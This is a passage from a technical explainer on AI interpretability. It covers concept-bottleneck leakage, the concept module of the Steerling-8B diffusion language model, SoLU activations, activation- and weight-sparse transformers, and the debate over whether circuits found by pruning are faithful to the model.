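Cardinals and summer tanagers can both have red wings, so the correct label for "red wings" is 1 for both. Suppose g gives 0.91 for every cardinal and 0.93 for every tanager. Both values are good predictions of the concept, and the training penalty for them differs by only about 0.02. But f can calculate

score for tanager = 400 × (red wings − 0.92)

This is −4 for a cardinal and 4 for a tanager, which gives the cardinal a 2% chance of being a tanager and the tanager a 98% chance. The network distinguishes the two species almost perfectly by a feature they share. Someone reading the concept values would see two birds with red wings and would not know why the predictions differ.

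This is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information about the class that g's values add to the true concept labels:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the true labels, ĉ is g's values and H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird has red wings leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether the value is 0.91 or 0.93 leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this task leakage from inter-concept leakage, in which one concept's value carries information about another.

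According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage means that a concept's value can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present. Leakage also interferes with correcting values by hand. If a birdwatcher corrects a cardinal's value for red wings from 0.91 to 1, the score for tanager jumps from −4 to 32, and the network, which had identified the bird correctly, now gets it wrong.

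Joint training encourages leakage because leakage helps f predict the class. But leakage can also occur when g is trained only to predict the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that g's continuous outputs preserve some of the structure of the original data. For example, if g gives tanagers slightly higher scores for red wings, f can learn to use the difference.

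There is also evidence that g may not detect the named concept at all. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of the input influences a unit, and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A unit for wing colour, for example, might depend on parts of the picture other than the wing. Saliency maps can be unreliable, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

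### Reducing leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the example, both species get a 1, so f can't distinguish them. Leakage is still possible if g and f are trained together, because g could encode the class in patterns of wrong concept predictions. Rounding also discards g's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) states that rounding causes more leakage, which contradicts the other studies and is hard to reconcile with the example.

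Another option is independent training, which gives f a 1 for both species, so f never learns to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.93. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) trains f this way but gives it the probabilities at test time, which keeps some information about uncertainty. However, f must then handle intermediate values that were absent from its training data.

Some researchers blame leakage on concept lists that are too short to predict the class. They add unnamed units to carry the missing information, so that the named units don't have to. This may make the names more accurate, but part of the prediction then has no explanation. Other designs represent each concept with several numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that even the standard design lacks a true bottleneck.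 Training a unit to predict its concept ensures that the unit contains information about the concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information.

Whether to remove leakage depends on what the model is for. If the concept list omits something important, leakage can make predictions more accurate, so a user who only wants the right species may accept it, but someone who relies on the concept values to check the model's reasoning shouldn't.

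### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so newer bottlenecks often get their concepts from other models. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites two early examples, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* and *Language in a Bottle*. In this approach, a language model lists features that might identify each class, such as "a black mask" for a cardinal. A model such as CLIP then scores how well each image matches each feature, and these scores replace human labels.

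This makes it easy to build a bottleneck with hundreds of concepts, but it also adds ways for a unit's name to be wrong. The language model may suggest something that a photograph can't show, such as a loud song. CLIP would still score every photograph for it, and the resulting unit would track whatever those scores reflect.

Researchers have also put concept bottlenecks into models that generate text or other sequences. No fixed list of concepts can cover everything such a model needs, so these designs usually add unnamed units. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier concept bottleneck model for protein sequences and Backpack language models, which attach several interpretable vectors to each token instead of using named concepts. They say these earlier models are much smaller than their own, Steerling-8B, and have far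 fewer concepts.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Steerling-8B works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

Madsen and colleagues first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text. They used a language model to generate about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. They then grouped the tags into 33,732 labels, nearly all for topics, and trained a smaller model to assign the labels to the 11 billion passages in the training data.

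They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well different names fitted the words most typical of a concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This suggests that the automatic names summarize the words well, although the comparison covered only 34 concepts. The test doesn't show that the units in Steerling-8B track those concepts.

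The concept module sits between the model's last layer and its output scores. It divides the last layer's activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

where k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by the concept's activation, and u is the same sum for unnamed concepts, of which there are about three times as many. The residual r is whatever remains. As with a neuron's output vector, projecting each part onto the vocabulary shows what it adds to a token's score. Suppose h is (3, 2) and the list of numbers for the token "oven" is (1, 1):

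| Part | Vector | Added to the score of "oven" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept "cooking": 0.8 × (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| Unnamed concept: 0.5 × (2, 3) | (1, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 5.0 |

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation of this kind faithful if it meets two conditions for a given set of interventions:

- Agreement: the explanation's numbers predict the effects of the interventions to within a chosen tolerance.
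- Validity: training has prepared the model for the states that the interventions create.

In the example, the explanation predicts that removing "cooking" from the sum lowers the score of "oven" by 1.6. The score falls by exactly this much if the other parts stay fixed.

Validity addresses the problem that ablation may replace a value with one the network has never encountered. To measure how much a word in the prompt matters, a researcher can replace it with the token that marks a hidden word. This token appeared constantly in Steerling-8B's training, so the replacement doesn't put the model in an unfamiliar state.

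The researchers steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the activations in earlier layers. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered, and steering also made the text less coherent. They attribute both problems to the fact that the model had not been trained with such interventions, so they added four short training phases that included them. Over these phases, a language model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 2 rose from 1.07 to 1.25 for how clearly the target concept appeared, and from 0.97 to 1.06 for text quality. The combined score was then 1.15, about the same as naming the concept in the prompt had achieved before these phases.

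Neither condition guarantees that a concept's name is right. The arithmetic in the table would still work if the first concept were named "tax law" or if its vector were random, because the residual makes up any difference. Madsen and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, inherent interpretability, which also requires accurate descriptions and a sufficiently small unexplained part. They give the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. Such leakage is compatible with both agreement and validity, because the unit's numbers could correctly predict the effect of every intervention even though its name is incomplete.

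To prevent leakage, they often replaced the predicted activations of named concepts with the labels during training. This is similar to independent training, but they gradually phased it out. By the end, the model relied entirely on its own continuous values, which can allow leakage to develop.

### How much do the named concepts explain?

The three parts in the concept module always add up to the original activation, so the module by itself doesn't force information through the named concepts. Training encourages the model to use them, partly by randomly dropping the residual. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual altogether, but they kept it because the model was much less capable without it.

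They report that concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 87.6% of the output scores, rising to 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. By the same measure, concepts account for 82% of the score for "oven" in the example, but the named one accounts for only 32%. A high figure therefore shows that the residual is small, but it is little guide to how much of the output a person could understand from the names.

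The reported error of 0.002 in detecting named concepts is also weak evidence of accuracy, because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage in a test set. A predictor that ignored the text and always gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have an error of about 0.002.

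Better evidence comes from projecting each named concept's vector onto the vocabulary. A language model rated how well the tokens each vector promotes match the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This suggests many of the vectors affect the output appropriately. It doesn't show that the concepts are active on the right texts, or that their activations carry no hidden information. These results also come from the company that built the model. A useful independent test would look for passages where a concept's activation predicts something unrelated to its name.

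### What does it cost in capability?

Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale. But their measurements are hard to interpret, because the concept list stayed the same size in every model. The module therefore makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models look unusually bad and the improvement with scale look steeper. For conventional next-token models, the fitted curves even imply that the version with concepts would eventually have the lower loss, which is hard to believe.

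The comparison with other models gives a rough idea of the cost at full size:

| Model | Average on 7 tests, before instruction training | Average on 6 tests, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

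Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models, which all used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, the gap was about 26%, on a partly different set of tests. None of the other models is recent, and the gap would probably be wider against the best small models of 2026.

It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the concept module. Steerling-8B also had less training, and its developers say its main training run included too little mathematics and code. A schedule that hid too many tokens late in that run harmed the model further, although a second stage of training repaired much of the damage. Measuring how much the named concepts reduce performance would require a model of the same size, trained on the same data in the same way, without the concept module.

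## Can training make units easier to read without naming them in advance?

A concept bottleneck needs a list of names before training starts, and the list is never complete. Researchers can instead train a network under constraints that should make its units readable, then work out what the units mean afterwards. Some constraints limit how many units are active at once, and others limit how many connections each unit has. Both kinds have produced much more readable units in small models. But some information can end up where it is harder to see, and the most thorough method takes far too much compute for large models.

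### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a transformer's MLP blocks. In their version, SoLU, a neuron's activation depends on the weighted sums of all the neurons in its layer:

activation of neuron i = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

The fraction, called the softmax, is close to 1 for a neuron whose sum is far above the others, and small when many other neurons have sums at least as large.

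| Weighted sums of four neurons | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The first and last rows both start as vectors of length 4. SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged and shrinks the last to length 1. It therefore preserves a feature that has its own neuron much better than one spread over several neurons, which creates an incentive during training to align features with neurons.

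SoLU on its own made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the layer's average activation from each neuron and divides by the standard deviation. With this change, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

Three of the researchers tested readability by spending one or two minutes per neuron looking at text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons from each version, a gap that small could easily be chance.

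Some of the newly readable neurons were quite specific. Three responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of the three responded to it in English. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on early-layer neurons like these in ordinary models.

### What LayerNorm lets through

The LayerNorm that restored performance also reverses part of SoLU's effect. For example, it maps both (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0) to (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm can restore it to full size whenever nothing stronger is active. Someone who inspects the activations before LayerNorm sees only tiny values and may ignore them.

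Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but it is consistent with the finding that SoLU models perform worse without LayerNorm. If models need features that don't line up with neurons, SoLU made some features easier to read and may have made others harder.

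They later warned that they had become more pessimistic about their measure of readability, because it covers only strong activations. SoLU is designed to keep strong activations clean, so the measure is especially likely to overstate how readable SoLU models are. The finding that two models can perform equally well while one is easier to read is more durable. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer became readable after ordinary architectural changes, also supports this finding.

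### Allowing only a few units at a time

SoLU discourages weak activations but doesn't remove them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a stricter rule in *Sparse Transformer*. For every token, each MLP block keeps the 8 largest of its 8,192 neuron activations and sets the rest to zero. They trained a small model with this rule on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

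A language model described 100 random neurons and then used each description to tell active examples from inactive ones. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for those from one with as many neurons. Detection scores don't penalize broad descriptions much, but that applies to all three models.

The model had to be wider than an ordinary one, which needed only 1,024 neurons per block to reach the same loss. According to a curve that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. That is encouraging, but nobody knows whether this relationship holds for models that do more than generate children's stories.

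Because the model's units are known, researchers can also use it to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its MLP blocks and compared the learned features with the neurons' output vectors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the SAE 0.47. An SAE can therefore miss the units a network uses even when those units are sparse and readable, the case SAEs are designed for.

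*Codebook Features* (2023) makes the units discrete as well as sparse. It replaces the output of an MLP block or attention head with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list, the codebook. If the codebook includes (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), a block that would have produced (2.9, 1.2) might pass on (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). A code is either in use or not, so an explanation doesn't have to account for different strengths of activation. Unlike an SAE's features, the codes are all that the rest of the network receives from that component.

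A third approach is to build a mixture-of-experts model from many very small experts, in the hope that each will specialize. One example is Monet ("mixture of monosemantic experts"), which *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cites. Even ordinary mixtures of experts may help. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a probe limited to one neuron often detects a concept almost perfectly in these models, but does much worse in dense models. Korznikov and colleagues, however, state that the units in such models remain polysemantic. Both can be true, because a neuron that detects one concept may also respond to others, and routing may make neurons look more selective than they are.

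### Holding most weights at zero

Even a neuron with one clear meaning may have thousands of connections, which make its role hard to trace. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

After each training step, the researchers keep the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the others to zero. For example, if a table may keep two of its four weights, then 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return. If later steps push the third weight up to 0.75, it replaces the second. The researchers start with all weights in use and gradually reduce the number over the first half of training, which gives useful connections time to emerge.

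With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, because every neuron that uses the concept would need connections to all of them. Weight sparsity also rules out most of the stray connections that overlapping features would cause. Gao and colleagues also limited activations, but only mildly, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

### Cutting a model down to one task

The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues devised 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it:

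1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream.
2. Apply mean ablation to every node that is switched off, using averages over the training data.
3. Train the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimize the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that is still on.
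4. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its nodes. On average across tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

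### The circuit that closes a string

The simplest published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It records whether a string opened with (" or (' and closes it to match.

Two neurons in the first MLP block recognize quotation marks. The first is positive for both single and double marks, while the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 then carries this information to the end of the string. In an attention head, each token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The head multiplies the query by each key, uses a softmax to turn the results into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. Here the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is a positive constant.

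With invented numbers and a query of 1, the calculation for the text print("hello looks like this:

| | print | (" | hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, from the quote detector | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Value, from the quote-type neuron | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The head's output is 0.987 × 3 ≈ 2.96, and a positive output raises the score of the double closing mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would be −3 and the output −2.96, which favours the single closing mark.

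This explains the behaviour down to individual weights, which few accounts of a language model do, but it covers only one task. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues report that some but not all of the nodes have the same single meaning on ordinary code.

A second circuit provides better evidence that such explanations are faithful, because it led to a prediction that could have failed. The model should write ]] to close a nested list and ] to close a flat one. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head triggers ]] if the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two brackets in 10 tokens would give 0.2, and the model would correctly write ]]. Two brackets in 40 tokens would give only 0.05, so it would wrongly write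 ]. The full, unpruned model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused the opposite error, making the model write ]] when ] was correct.

The researchers studied three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the first. Its 6 channels have 283 other connections, and the diagram leaves out components with another 1,217.

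### Pruning can find a circuit that the model doesn't use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several checks suggest that they didn't match how the models did the tasks.

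In one test, Drori set a nonsensical task in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes. A model is unlikely to contain a mechanism for the nonsensical task, so the pruning must have assembled one from parts that serve other purposes.

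Another check used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two names in the pruning data were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could match the pronoun to the first name or take a shortcut and choose the pronoun that didn't match the second. When both names were of the same sex, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits were using the shortcut instead of the model's own method. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names, with a negative sign, in the pruned one.

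Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. The results therefore weaken the 16-fold comparison, which relies on pruning alone, but don't refute the two circuits above. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. A commenter on the post suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models at several levels of sparsity to measure how much sparsity itself changes the conclusions.

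### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid the problem is to skip task-specific pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters by setting it to zero, collecting the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and having a language model write a short Python rule that picks out such tokens. One rule checked whether the token was "import" or "from".

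To test a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. The first restoration had to undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight, and the second at most 25%. For example, if removing the weight raised the loss by 0.0004, restoring it where the rule applies might undo 90% of that increase and restoring it everywhere else only 5%, which would meet both limits. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and keep working on new text.

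| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on ten new sets of text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparse training clearly helped, but about 85–90% of the remaining weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation. Some of those weights may follow rules that the method can't express, since most of its rules involve only one or two tokens. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

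Examining a neuron's individual input weights can improve on a description of the whole neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active on numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that different weights handle numbers with one, two or three digits.

### Does a small readable model explain a large one?

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but probably not enough, because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. The researchers don't expect to train a leading model this way.

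Their scaling results are more encouraging. When they made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. At a fixed size, removing more weights also shrank the circuits but made the model worse. Extra width therefore improved the trade-off between circuit size and performance, which is evidence that making a model easier to read doesn't always make it less capable.

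Gao and colleagues' work doesn't resolve the worry about size, because all of their models are tiny and they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists that as an open problem. SoLU's benefit also held over a wide range of sizes before shrinking in the largest model. The tasks Gao and colleagues used all involve choosing between two tokens. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post (2025) about the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would handle something like a model's goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

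A sparse model could still be useful if it showed how an existing dense model works. Both predict mostly the same tokens poorly and both make the long-list mistake, which is a little evidence that they are alike. But models can make similar mistakes for different reasons, and readable neurons in one needn't correspond to individual neurons in the other. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

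Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back at every layer. They trained both to match the dense model's output, even when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other. They then found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

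These two tests show that a readable unit in one model can help find a direction that matters in another. They don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, because the bridges need only find a change with the right effect. The dense model also had just four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest applying bridges to a large model on one narrow subject, such as deception, which would need much less computing power than explaining the whole model.
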